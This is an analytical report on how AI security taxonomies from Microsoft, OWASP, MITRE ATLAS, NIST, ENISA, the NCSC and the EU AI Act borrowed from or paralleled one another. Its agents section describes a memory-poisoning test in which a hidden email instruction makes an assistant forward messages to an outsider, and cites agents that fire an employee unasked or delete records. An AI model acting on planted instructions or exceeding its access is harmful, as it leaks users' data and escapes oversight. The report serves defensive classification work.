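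**Improper output handling** means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. A web page might then run malicious code that the model wrote, an attack called cross-site scripting. Marshall and colleagues mention cross-site scripting in their entry on software dependencies, but as a flaw in the software around the model. They did not discuss malicious code in a model's output.

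**Misinformation** covers false output that people trust too much. Microsoft's definition of an unintentional failure could include some of these cases, but none of the six categories it lists for such failures is about a model inventing facts.

The 2023 edition also had an entry for model theft, but the Exchange does not link that attack to any entry in the 2026 edition. The table's eight entries include neither reprogramming by query nor Microsoft's concept of a malicious provider. The five new entries show no trace of Microsoft's concepts.

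The third edition's mappings to ATLAS and NIST do not change these conclusions. OWASP can add a mapping long after writing an entry, so a mapping is not evidence of where the entry came from.

### How the AI Exchange cites Microsoft

The AI Exchange is much longer than either list, with over 300 pages on threats to AI systems and defences against them. Van der Veer started it in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide", and OWASP now counts more than 170 authors. Its vocabulary has also spread to formal standards. OWASP reports that the project contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and another 70 to a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act.

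OWASP's *AI Security References*, the Exchange's reading list, links to Microsoft's failure mode taxonomy twice. The first link is under overviews of AI security threats, with ATLAS, both of NIST's taxonomies and work by the EU's cybersecurity agency, among others. The second is under miscellaneous resources, with a link to "Microsoft/MITRE tooling". OWASP says the page is for broader publications and that references on particular topics are elsewhere in the Exchange.

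The links show that someone on the project knew Microsoft's list, but they do not attribute any category to it, so they do not document borrowing. The early Exchange cited ATLAS more specifically. For example, its evasion section referred readers to the ATLAS technique Evade ML Model, and its section on data leaks referred them to LLM Data Leakage. These references are also further reading, but each concerns a particular attack.

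The Exchange also has a different structure from Microsoft's list. Its authors sort threats by where the attacker gets in, because the defences depend on that. Model theft therefore appears three times:

| How the attacker gets the model | Name in the current Exchange | Microsoft's 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| Sends queries and trains a copy on the answers | Model exfiltration | Model stealing |
| Breaks into the system that runs the model | Direct runtime model leak | No separate entry |
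| Breaks into the developers' systems | Direct development-time model leak | No separate entry |

OWASP's two projects can give different labels to the same finding. "Model Theft" in the Machine Learning Top 10 fits break-ins best, while Microsoft's "model stealing" covers only attacks that copy a model by querying it.

The Exchange uses "reprogramming" in the same sense as the old Top 10 entry. Its table of threats puts the word in brackets after "model poisoning runtime", which means altering a model that is already in use. The word no longer has Microsoft's meaning in either OWASP project, so its appearance in an OWASP document does not show that the document covers Microsoft's attack.

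A common source best explains the categories that the Exchange shares with Microsoft. The early Exchange and Marshall and colleagues describe model inversion in nearly the same way, as optimising an input to get the highest confidence from the model, but both descriptions fit the 2015 face reconstruction research that Microsoft cited. The early Exchange also gave the example of a car that reads stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs, which matches the *BadNets* experiment in Microsoft's list. It also used "oracle attack", a term from NIST's 2019 draft that is not in Microsoft's list.

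### Google, the Coalition for Secure AI and Cisco

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. Google attributes the framework to its own experience and practices, and describes years of work on matching security practices to AI. Google's account of its own work doesn't rule out other influences, but it gives no reason to treat Microsoft as the main one.

SAIF comes with a questionnaire that produces a list of risks for a particular system. Google's *SAIF Risk Assessment* gives Data Poisoning, Prompt Injection and Model Source Tampering as examples. Model Source Tampering overlaps with Microsoft's supply chain entry but has a different name. Google and Microsoft drew on a common source for poisoning, and the other two risks show no trace of Microsoft's influence.

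In July 2024, Google and other companies launched the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that works on shared security practices. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) presented it as the next step after SAIF. Microsoft was also a founding member, so its staff had a chance to influence the group's vocabulary.

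DailyAI's *Big Tech AI names join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* (2024) lists the risks that the coalition set out to address. Four of them are also in Microsoft's list: model stealing, data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion. They appear in that order, which differs from Microsoft's, and all four were established research terms. The coalition added prompt injection, large-scale abuse and gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private data from the updates that a model produces during training. In a shorter version that MeriTalk quoted, the coalition wrote "model theft" instead of "stealing" and grouped several attacks as "inference attacks". Because the coalition did not use these names consistently, a match with Microsoft's wording would be weak evidence of borrowing.

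The coalition's charter excludes misinformation, hallucinations and bias, among other topics. A finding about false output therefore falls outside the coalition's scope, though it fits in OWASP's LLM list.

The origin of the coalition's risk map is much clearer. CoSAI (2025) announced in September that Google had donated data from SAIF, including the map itself. SAIF is therefore the place to look for the origin of any entry that resembles one of Microsoft's. The coalition plans to keep updating the map, so Microsoft could still contribute entries. A dated change history would distinguish them from those Google donated.

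Cisco, which has its own AI security framework, was another founding member of the coalition. It also employed Hyrum Anderson, who had contributed to the Threat Matrix at Microsoft. Cisco's staff could have learned Microsoft's vocabulary through these connections, but they are not evidence that Cisco took any particular category from Microsoft.

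## Government guidance and law

In August 2022, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published principles for securing machine learning and referred readers to Microsoft's failure mode taxonomy for examples of attacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had cited Microsoft's threat modelling guidance in 2020, but only as a source for how AI systems are built. Official texts cite ATLAS, its predecessor the Threat Matrix, or NIST's taxonomies more often than Microsoft's work. The EU AI Act lists attacks without citing a source, and researchers were using all the terms in that list before the Act.

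### ENISA's threat list of 2020

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* came out in December 2020, two months after the Threat Matrix. It describes 74 threats to AI systems and the parts of a system that each one affects. ENISA and its expert group discussed creating a new terminology but decided that enough good ones existed. They named eight sources for their terms, including NIST's 2019 draft and MITRE, for which they linked to the Threat Matrix. Microsoft is not one of the eight, although it had helped write the matrix.

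ENISA cites Microsoft's threat modelling guidance in a different footnote, as one of nine sources for its model of the AI lifecycle, which runs from defining a business goal, through collecting data and training, to maintenance. ENISA does not say which part of the model came from Microsoft's guidance. The footnote is not evidence that ENISA took its names for attacks from Microsoft.

ENISA also cited STRIDE, Microsoft's much older scheme for finding threats to software. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. One of ENISA's 74 threats is called "Elevation-of-Privilege", which in ordinary security means gaining more access than the system's owner allowed. ENISA used it for exploiting a model to learn its parameters or to find out whether certain data was in the training set, which is called membership inference.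 The name is common in computer security, so ENISA did not necessarily take it from STRIDE.

Two other resemblances to Microsoft's list are misleading:

- **"Failure modes".** ENISA used this phrase for the ways in which a threat shows itself. Its footnote leads to an article unrelated to Microsoft, and engineers used the phrase long before 2019.
- **Deliberate and accidental causes.** ENISA covered both, as Microsoft did, but it sorted threats with a general taxonomy it already used for other technology. Some threats appear twice. "Label manipulation or weak labelling", for example, is listed under both nefarious activity and unintentional damage. Anyone translating an ENISA finding needs the category as well as the name.

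The definitions differ from Microsoft's too. ENISA defined adversarial examples as data with perturbations "imperceptible to the human eye". Microsoft's definition has no such condition, and its list includes printed eyewear that anyone can see. ENISA defined data poisoning as the "injection of erroneous/tampered/wrong data in the training set or the validation set". It rated poisoning as a threat to both integrity and availability, while Microsoft's table lists only integrity. ENISA also used "model poisoning" in an unusually narrow sense, to mean replacing a legitimate model file with a poisoned one.

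ENISA's entries for nefarious activity do not include reprogramming or the malicious provider, which are both on Microsoft's list, so we conclude that the entries the two lists share come from a common source.

### ENISA's 2021 report and the word "oracle"

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) recommended 37 security measures and listed the threats they address. ENISA started from its 2020 list and reviewed more than 200 documents, about half of them on security. It replaced many of the old names with three broad types of attack: evasion, poisoning and oracle.

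ENISA used "oracle" for attacks that probe a model with chosen inputs and study its outputs, including model extraction, membership inference and inversion. It took the term from NIST's 2019 draft, which it cited in its definition and which included the same three attacks under the term. Microsoft's list has no such category, so a finding labelled "oracle" could belong to any of three entries in it.

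ENISA added that attackers can use oracle attacks to prepare for evasion or poisoning. This resembles the lesson Microsoft said it had brought to the Threat Matrix, that attackers usually steal a model in order to evade it. But earlier research is enough to explain the similarity, since ENISA's references include *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), in which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model and used it to fool the original.

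The security references do not include Microsoft's 2019 list or the Threat Matrix, but they include at least five works that the list also cites, among them *BadNets* and the warfarin study. The nearest link to Microsoft is STRIDE-AI, Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani's adaptation of Microsoft's older STRIDE method for machine learning. Damiani was a member of ENISA's expert group, so STRIDE reached ENISA through academic work.

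ENISA's scope is closer to NIST's than to Microsoft's. It includes human error and unavailable services, but excludes algorithms that are not accurate enough for real situations. Several of Microsoft's unintentional failures, such as incomplete testing, are of that kind.

### The NCSC's machine learning principles

The clearest official citation of Microsoft's taxonomy is in the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning*. The NCSC advised readers to start by learning how attackers exploit machine learning, and said that "Microsoft's blog on Failure Modes in Machine Learning" and ATLAS outlined some of these attacks.

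The NCSC knew the list and considered it useful for developers, but that does not show that it adopted any of the 17 categories. Roke, a British technology company that developed the principles, described them as the result of its own research into weak points in machine learning. Roke wrote each principle to reduce a possible vulnerability at some stage of the lifecycle, and listed attacks that could exploit that vulnerability. It then tried the principles on its other projects, including one that trained AI to recognise cancerous growths in CT scans.

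The NCSC announced an updated edition on 22 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK* (2024). Both editions are often called the NCSC's machine learning principles, so a citation for the link to Microsoft should specify the August 2022 edition. The new edition, NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, does not specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Microsoft's categories of reward hacking and side effects both concern such systems, so the principles are a poor guide to either.

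In a blog post on the security of AI systems, NCSC staff also linked to an ATLAS case study, and they cited the 2022 principles when describing data poisoning as a known concern. A reader could follow those references to Microsoft's list, but the post's account of poisoning came from the principles and from newer research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues.

### The multinational guidelines of 2023 and 2024

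In November 2023, the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines use "AI" to mean machine learning applications and cover every type of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, which the NCSC's own principles do not cover.

The guidelines define adversarial machine learning (AML) as exploiting fundamental vulnerabilities in machine learning components, including hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. This definition is broader than NIST's taxonomy, which leaves ordinary software attacks to other documents, and closer in scope to Microsoft's 2019 list, which has entries for software dependencies and the supply chain. In the same passage, the guidelines name two attacks: prompt injection, which is not in Microsoft's list, and data poisoning,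 which was a research term before the list was published.

Microsoft contributed to the guidelines, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It had a chance to influence the wording, but the acknowledgement doesn't list what each organisation proposed. The further reading includes ATLAS, NIST's 2019 draft and Counterfit, Microsoft's open-source tool for testing AI models. The inclusion of Counterfit is a software recommendation and isn't evidence of where the vocabulary came from.

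The US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* expanded the deployment and operation sections of the 2023 guidelines and added advice from a guide to using AI that the Australian Cyber Security Centre had published with other governments. That guide referred readers to ATLAS for attackers' tactics and used NIST's AML taxonomy to introduce data poisoning. Government guidance could by then be linked to MITRE's work through another government guide, and to Microsoft's work even less directly.

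### The UK code of practice and the ETSI standard

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. It asks organisations to consider AI-specific attacks when they model threats, and gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples. All three names are in Microsoft's 2019 list, but they were also in NIST's draft of October 2019 and in earlier research, so this report classifies the overlap as common source.

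The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a companion to the code, references ATLAS, NIST's AML taxonomy, both multinational texts and two guides from Singapore's cyber security agency. An organisation that follows the code is therefore likely to describe its findings in MITRE's or NIST's terms.

The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the British code in 2025, then developed the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both documents took their shared vocabulary from the code, so a match between the code and the standard should count as one piece of evidence.

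The term "inference attack" has different meanings in different organisations' guidance. The contents list of an older ETSI report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report*, divides attacks into "training attacks", which include poisoning and backdoors, and "inference attacks", which include evasion. "Inference" here means the stage at which a trained model processes new inputs. The Coalition for Secure AI has used "inference attacks" for attacks that work out something private about a model's data. An "inference attack" in an ETSI report may therefore be what Microsoft calls a perturbation attack, unrelated to membership inference.

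### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires technical measures to address certain attacks "where appropriate". The Act does not define these attacks separately, so the paragraph's short explanations are the ones that matter legally.

| Term in Article 15(5) | The law's explanation | Closest terms in Microsoft's 2019 list | Closest terms in NIST's 2025 taxonomy |
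|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Attacks that try to manipulate the training data set | Poisoning attack | Data Poisoning |
| Model poisoning | Attacks that try to manipulate pre-trained components used in training | Attacking the supply chain; backdoor | Model Poisoning; Supply Chain Attacks |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | "Inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | Perturbation attack; adversarial example in the physical domain | Evasion |
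| Confidentiality attacks | None | Model inversion; membership inference; model stealing | Privacy compromises |
| Model flaws | None | No single equivalent | No single equivalent |

Lawmakers used NIST's term "evasion" rather than Microsoft's "perturbation". They also used "model poisoning", a NIST category that has no entry of its own in Microsoft's list. "Confidentiality" is closer to Microsoft's table than to NIST's current "privacy", but it is a standard security term that NIST also used in 2019. "Membership inference" appears only in the Act's introductory recitals, as an example of an attack on a trained model. Nothing in the list is distinctive enough to point to Microsoft, so the verdict is "common source".

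The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks were added during the legislative process. A comparison based on the proposal would therefore omit half of the terms now in the law.

The paragraph can also apply to attacks it does not name, because it begins by requiring resilience against unauthorised people who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". This could cover reprogramming, which changes what a system is used for, and prompt injection, which can change its outputs. Microsoft's unintentional failures fit better under the previous paragraph, which deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Putting accidents and attacks in one article resembles Microsoft's approach, but product safety law has long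 had to deal with both.

The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the application date for high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Many guides to the Act still give the old dates, so it is safer to plan compliance from the amended text in the EU's Official Journal.

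### Newer texts from NIST, ISO and the NCSC

NIST released a preliminary draft of its cyber profile for AI (IR 8596) in December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It groups its advice by the security outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its systems, so it has no list of attacks to compare with Microsoft's. For attacks on models, it relies on NIST's own adversarial machine learning (AML) taxonomy, so any link to Microsoft is at most indirect.

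ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It became a draft international standard in 2025, when national standards bodies could vote and comment on it. The finished standard may differ from the draft, so a citation should give the stage and year printed on the copy. OWASP's AI Exchange contributed to the project, so it is the first place to look for the origin of the standard's terms. The Exchange credits no category to Microsoft, so a common source is the best explanation for any resemblance between the ISO text and Microsoft's list.

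The NCSC has also produced a paper on adversarial attacks against AI. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* reports that the paper introduces a common language for threat modelling and collaboration. The NCSC separated attacks that exploit weaknesses in machine learning from broader cyberattacks, and NIST draws a similar boundary. Microsoft wanted a common language in 2019, but NIST wanted one too, so the shared aim is not evidence that the NCSC borrowed from Microsoft.

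### How Microsoft's ideas reach official texts

Officials can bring a Microsoft idea directly into a government text by citing the Microsoft document it comes from. The best example is the NCSC's 2022 reference to the failure mode taxonomy. That reference gave readers access to the whole list, including rare categories such as reprogramming that the Threat Matrix and NIST left out.

Microsoft's concepts more often reach government guidance through MITRE. In an early documented example, ENISA named the Threat Matrix as a source for its terms just after Microsoft had helped write it. The UK government later referred to ATLAS. Apart from the Azure and Edge AI case studies, most ATLAS entries do not credit Microsoft, so a technique that a government cites from ATLAS is not necessarily Microsoft's idea.

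The table lists the sources that connect each official text to the other frameworks. The verdicts cover only attack categories, because a text can cite Microsoft for something else.

| Official text | Relevant sources or contributors | Verdict on Microsoft's attack categories |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA, AI threats, December 2020 | Microsoft's threat modelling guidance, for the lifecycle; STRIDE; Threat Matrix; NIST's 2019 draft | Common source |
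| ENISA, machine learning algorithms, December 2021 | NIST's 2019 draft; STRIDE-AI | Common source; "oracle" came from NIST |
| NCSC principles, August 2022 | Microsoft's failure mode taxonomy; ATLAS | Documented citation of the whole list, with no particular category credited |
| NCSC principles, May 2024 | The 2023 multinational guidelines | No documented borrowing |
| Multinational development guidelines, November 2023 | ATLAS; NIST's 2019 draft; Microsoft as a contributor and for its testing tool | Common source |
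| Multinational deployment guidance, April 2024 | The 2023 guidelines; Australian guidance that cites ATLAS and NIST | No documented borrowing |
| UK code of practice and its guide, 2025 | ATLAS; NIST's AML taxonomy; both multinational texts | Common source |
| ETSI TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | The UK code | Common source, through the code |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None named | Common source |
| NIST cyber profile for AI, draft of December 2025 | NIST's AML taxonomy | No trace |
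| ISO/IEC 27090, draft of 2025 | OWASP's AI Exchange, as a contributor | Common source |

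## AI agents: Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy and the exchange with OWASP, MITRE and NIST

OWASP published a guide to threats against AI agents in February 2025, two months before Microsoft published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. Microsoft listed the guide among its influences, helped review OWASP's later Top 10 for agents, and then organised product advice around that list. The evidence that OWASP influenced Microsoft's agent vocabulary is stronger than the evidence of the reverse. MITRE developed its first set of agent techniques with the security company Zenity.

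### What an agent adds to the attack surface

If an attacker misleads an ordinary chatbot, the result is a bad answer. An AI agent carries out the steps it chooses, so a misled agent may send a file, delete a record or run a program.

Agents act through tools, such as a calendar or a database connection. The December 2025 edition of OWASP's *Agentic AI* gives the example of a workplace assistant that can read a user's files and send calendar invitations. An attacker plants instructions in something the assistant reads. The assistant then searches for sensitive information and sends it to the attacker in an invitation, even though neither tool has a flaw.

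Memory lets an agent keep information between sessions, so an instruction stored once can affect work weeks later. An agent also often has more access than the person using it. An attacker who has no right to query a database might trick an agent into running the query. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem. In a system with several agents, each may trust what the others report. If one wrongly judges a suspicious payment legitimate, the rest may pass it along without checking.

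### How Microsoft compiled its taxonomy

Microsoft's AI red team released *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in April 2025. The paper describes a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a system could fail and what would follow. The team tested existing agents, reviewed code and threat models, consulted groups across Microsoft and interviewed outside developers. It also considered designs that nobody had built yet.

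Bryan and colleagues don't report how many people they interviewed or which failures they had actually seen. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) described the first version as "largely forward-looking".

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar worked on both this taxonomy and the 2019 list. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presented the taxonomy as a continuation of that list and of the Threat Matrix.

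Bryan and colleagues classify the taxonomy's 27 failures as novel or existing, and as security or safety failures. Novel failures are unique to agents, while existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI, typically by harming users or society.

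| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6 | 4 |
| Existing | 10 | 7 |

The main categories include:

| Failure | Group | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Novel, security | An attacker gives an existing agent new instructions or a model the attacker controls |
| Agent injection | Novel, security | An attacker adds a malicious agent to a system of several agents |
| Agent impersonation | Novel, security | An attacker adds an agent that the others mistake for an existing one |
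| Agent provisioning poisoning | Novel, security | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents |
| Agent flow manipulation | Novel, security | An attacker skips, redirects or ends steps in the agents' work |
| Memory poisoning | Existing, security | An attacker adds content to an agent's memory that affects its later actions |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | Existing, security | An attacker avoids a required human approval or persuades someone to approve a harmful action |
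| Excessive agency | Existing, security | An agent with too little direction takes actions that nobody expected of it |
| Organisational knowledge loss | Novel, safety | An organisation relies on agents until its staff can no longer do the work |
| Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | Existing, safety | An agent asks for approval without giving enough information to judge the request |

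"Novel" in Microsoft's paper describes the kind of system, not who identified the failure first. For example, OWASP's guide had covered the impersonation of agents two months earlier. Names also vary within Microsoft's paper, where "Function compromise and malicious functions" in the overview becomes "Tool compromise" in the detailed section.

### The memory poisoning test

For a case study, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and let it decide what to store in its memory. The first email it received contained a hidden instruction to forward later messages on a certain subject to an outsider. They then tested the assistant with 30 ordinary emails, of which ten called for a reply, ten for a notification to the user and ten for no action. The ten that called for a reply were all about the subject in the hidden instruction.

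The attack worked in 4 of those 10 cases. In the other 6, the assistant answered without consulting its memory. The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory before replying, and the success rate rose to over 80%. A developer who made the same change to get better-informed replies would also make the assistant easier to attack.

Ten emails are too few for a precise rate. With 4 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 69%. Bryan and colleagues give no count for the higher figure, and they tested only one model in one design. Their explanation for the increase is more useful than either percentage, because they traced the failed attacks to the missing memory check.

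The poisoned assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Bryan and colleagues recommend requiring outside authentication or validation before an agent stores a memory, and checking what it retrieves before it acts.

### What changed from the 2019 list

Microsoft's 2019 list divided failures by whether an adversary caused them, while the 2025 taxonomy divides them by their effects. The 2019 "intentional" category therefore does not translate directly into the 2025 "security" category. In the paper's example of excessive agency, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee without asking. The taxonomy counts this as a security failure even though there is no attacker.

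The 2025 taxonomy again covers accidents as well as attacks, unlike ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. It also adds social harms that the 2019 list lacked, such as bias and unhealthy attachment to an agent. In one of its safety examples, an agent whose job is to add records to a nearly full database deletes the existing records to make room. This is close to the older categories of side effects and reward hacking.

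OWASP's guide also covers some failures that involve no attacker. Its table of threats says "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" arise "without direct malicious input". A later description of the same threat also includes attackers who exploit prompt injection, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether someone caused the failure deliberately.

Most of Microsoft's 2019 attacks have no entry in the 2025 taxonomy, including perturbation, model inversion, membership inference, model stealing, reprogramming and the malicious provider. Bryan and colleagues left out failures that an agent inherits from its model, so the omissions do not mean that Microsoft had abandoned these categories. An analyst still needs the 2019 list for a finding about a stolen model.

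The 2025 taxonomy still includes poisoning, but in new forms, since an attacker can now poison an agent's memory or the documents it consults. The supply chain had its own entry in 2019, was missing in 2025 and returned in 2026.

### Who published first

| Date | Publication | Connection to the others |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | NIST's technical blog on agent hijacking | OWASP and Microsoft both refer to it |
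| February 2025 | First edition of OWASP's guide | Microsoft lists it as an influence |
| April 2025 | Microsoft's taxonomy | Lists OWASP, NIST and academic research |
| September 2025 | Agent techniques in ATLAS | Zenity helped develop them |
| December 2025 | OWASP's Top 10 for agents and version 1.1 of its guide | Staff from Microsoft, NIST and Zenity reviewed the Top 10 |
| Before May 2026 | Microsoft's product advice | Follows OWASP's Top 10 |
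| June 2026 | Second version of Microsoft's taxonomy | The announcement names none of the other frameworks |
| November 2026 | NIST's draft on attacks against agentic systems | Later than both versions of Microsoft's taxonomy |

Bryan and colleagues include OWASP's guide among 13 works that "framed the context and influenced this paper", but do not link it there to any particular failure. In a footnote to their discussion of how organisations lose knowledge, they cite the "Overreliance" entry in OWASP's 2023 list for language model applications. Researchers were already using that word, so the footnote shows that Bryan and colleagues used OWASP's entry, but not that the idea originated there.

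OWASP's guide does not credit Microsoft for any threat. It names NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academic research and industry work, including a list from the company Precize. That list, *Agentic AI Top10 Vulnerability* by Manral, Huang and Sheriff, has entries on manipulating an agent's memory and on leaving out the human checker. Ken Huang edited the list and contributed to OWASP's guide. Bryan and colleagues also cite one of Huang's software projects, so some ideas could have reached both OWASP and Microsoft through him.

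The guide's first edition had 15 threats, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*, and the December edition has 17. The two extra threats appear to be the last in the list, abuse of the protocols that connect agents (T16) and supply chain compromise (T17). Elsewhere, the December edition still says that OWASP has not added a supply chain threat because its list for language models covers the subject. This is further evidence that T17 was a late addition.

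### OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 on 9 December 2025, drawing on its earlier agent guidance and work with more than 100 experts. Each risk has a code starting with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative.

| Code | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker redirects the agent's goals or plans |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
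| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits access that an agent has inherited or received from others |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, agent or update channel is unsafe |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs harmful code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False stored information affects later decisions |
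| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, intercepts or changes messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust an agent too much and approve something unsafe |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent drifts from its purpose or comes under an attacker's control |

The announcement *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names 11 members of the expert review board. They include Pete Bryan and Dan Jones from Microsoft's AI red team, Apostol Vassilev from NIST, Hyrum Anderson from Cisco and Michael Bargury, a leader of Zenity, which helped write ATLAS's agent techniques. People behind both the Microsoft and NIST taxonomies therefore reviewed the same list as Bargury. Any of them could have suggested a term, but the announcement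 does not credit entries to individual reviewers.

Some names also changed during drafting. The slides in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) give ASI01 as both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack", and ASI06 as both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning". They also say that John Sotiropoulos wrote the UK government's implementation guide for its AI security code, which gave OWASP's work a personal link to official guidance.

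### The agent techniques in ATLAS

According to Zenity Labs, Zenity first contributed to ATLAS in March 2025, when MITRE added eight techniques and four sub-techniques from Zenity's catalogue of attacks on generative AI. As part of the same collaboration, Zenity contributed a case study about Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. In Zenity Labs' account, an outsider takes control of the assistant, and a user who asks it for a supplier's bank details gets a fraudulent answer.

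In September 2025, MITRE added seven techniques and seven sub-techniques specifically about agents. Zenity and MITRE adapted them from Zenity's AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source catalogue based on Zenity's research and other published work. Several of the 14 involve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and passes them to a model.

| Attacker's purpose | Entries added in September 2025 |
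|---|---|
| Make a change last | AI Agent Context Poisoning, with sub-techniques for Memory and Thread; Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Find out what an agent can do | Discover AI Agent Configuration, with sub-techniques for Embedded Knowledge, Tool Definitions and Activation Triggers |
| Collect login details | RAG Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| Collect data | Data from AI Services, with sub-techniques for RAG Databases and AI Agent Tools |
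| Send data out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

Two of these entries fit Microsoft's email test. Planting the instruction is AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory, and forwarding the messages is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Microsoft published the test five months before MITRE added the entries, so the test could have been among the "other published work" that Zenity used. But Zenity does not name it, and the resemblance is too general to conclude that the entries probably borrowed from it.

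Zenity continued to contribute in 2026 and lists AI Service API (AML.T0096) among the techniques it helped shape in that year's first update. Microsoft is not publicly credited with any particular agent technique.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST's January 2025 blog discussed how to test agents for "agent hijacking". OWASP explains the term as an attack in which an agent takes in manipulated data and carries out unintended actions, which makes it a form of indirect prompt injection. OWASP's guide borrows the term from NIST, linking to the blog in its definition of tool misuse and using the term again under goal manipulation.

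NIST's AML taxonomy, published in March 2025, a month before Microsoft's taxonomy, has only a short section on agents. Vassilev and colleagues write that agents are open to the same attacks as the generative models inside them, including direct and indirect prompt injection. The consequences can be worse because agents have tools, so a hijacked agent might run an attacker's code or send data out of the system where it works. The section does not divide agent failures into categories of its own.

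NIST's November 2026 draft on agentic systems is a better place to look for Microsoft's influence, since its writers could have read both versions of Microsoft's taxonomy. Terms such as "memory poisoning" are now too common to prove much, but "agent provisioning poisoning" would be better evidence because the name is rarer and OWASP has no separate entry for that attack. NIST may still change its terms after the comment period.

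### OWASP's categories in Microsoft's advice

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, written before May 2026, borrows all ten of OWASP's risks and uses their ASI codes to describe controls in two Microsoft products. Microsoft calls the risks "failure modes", its own term since 2019, so readers could mistake OWASP's categories for Microsoft's.

The page matches product controls to nine of the ten codes. The exception is ASI06, memory and context poisoning, the subject of Microsoft's case study. The page links to a separate, fuller mapping, so Microsoft may have controls for ASI06 that this page doesn't list.

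### Microsoft's 2026 revision

Microsoft added seven failures to its taxonomy in June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents. Most have a close counterpart in earlier work by OWASP or MITRE. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) in the table is a standard way to connect models to outside tools.

| Added in June 2026 | Meaning | Closest earlier entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component contains instructions that change an agent's behaviour | OWASP's T17 and ASI04 |
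| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | OWASP's T6 and ASI01 |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that a coordinating agent does not check | OWASP's T14, on attacks through delegation and trust |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but gives the agent instructions | No separate entry |
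| Session context contamination | Information introduced early in a session biases later steps | ATLAS's AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread |
| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust between an agent and its connected tools | OWASP's T16 |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | ATLAS's Discover AI Agent Configuration |

Six of the seven have such a counterpart, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks, because all three organisations were responding to the same new products and attacks. For example, Microsoft counted 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025, so any competent team would probably have added a category for such software. Microsoft credits its own red team's work for the revision.

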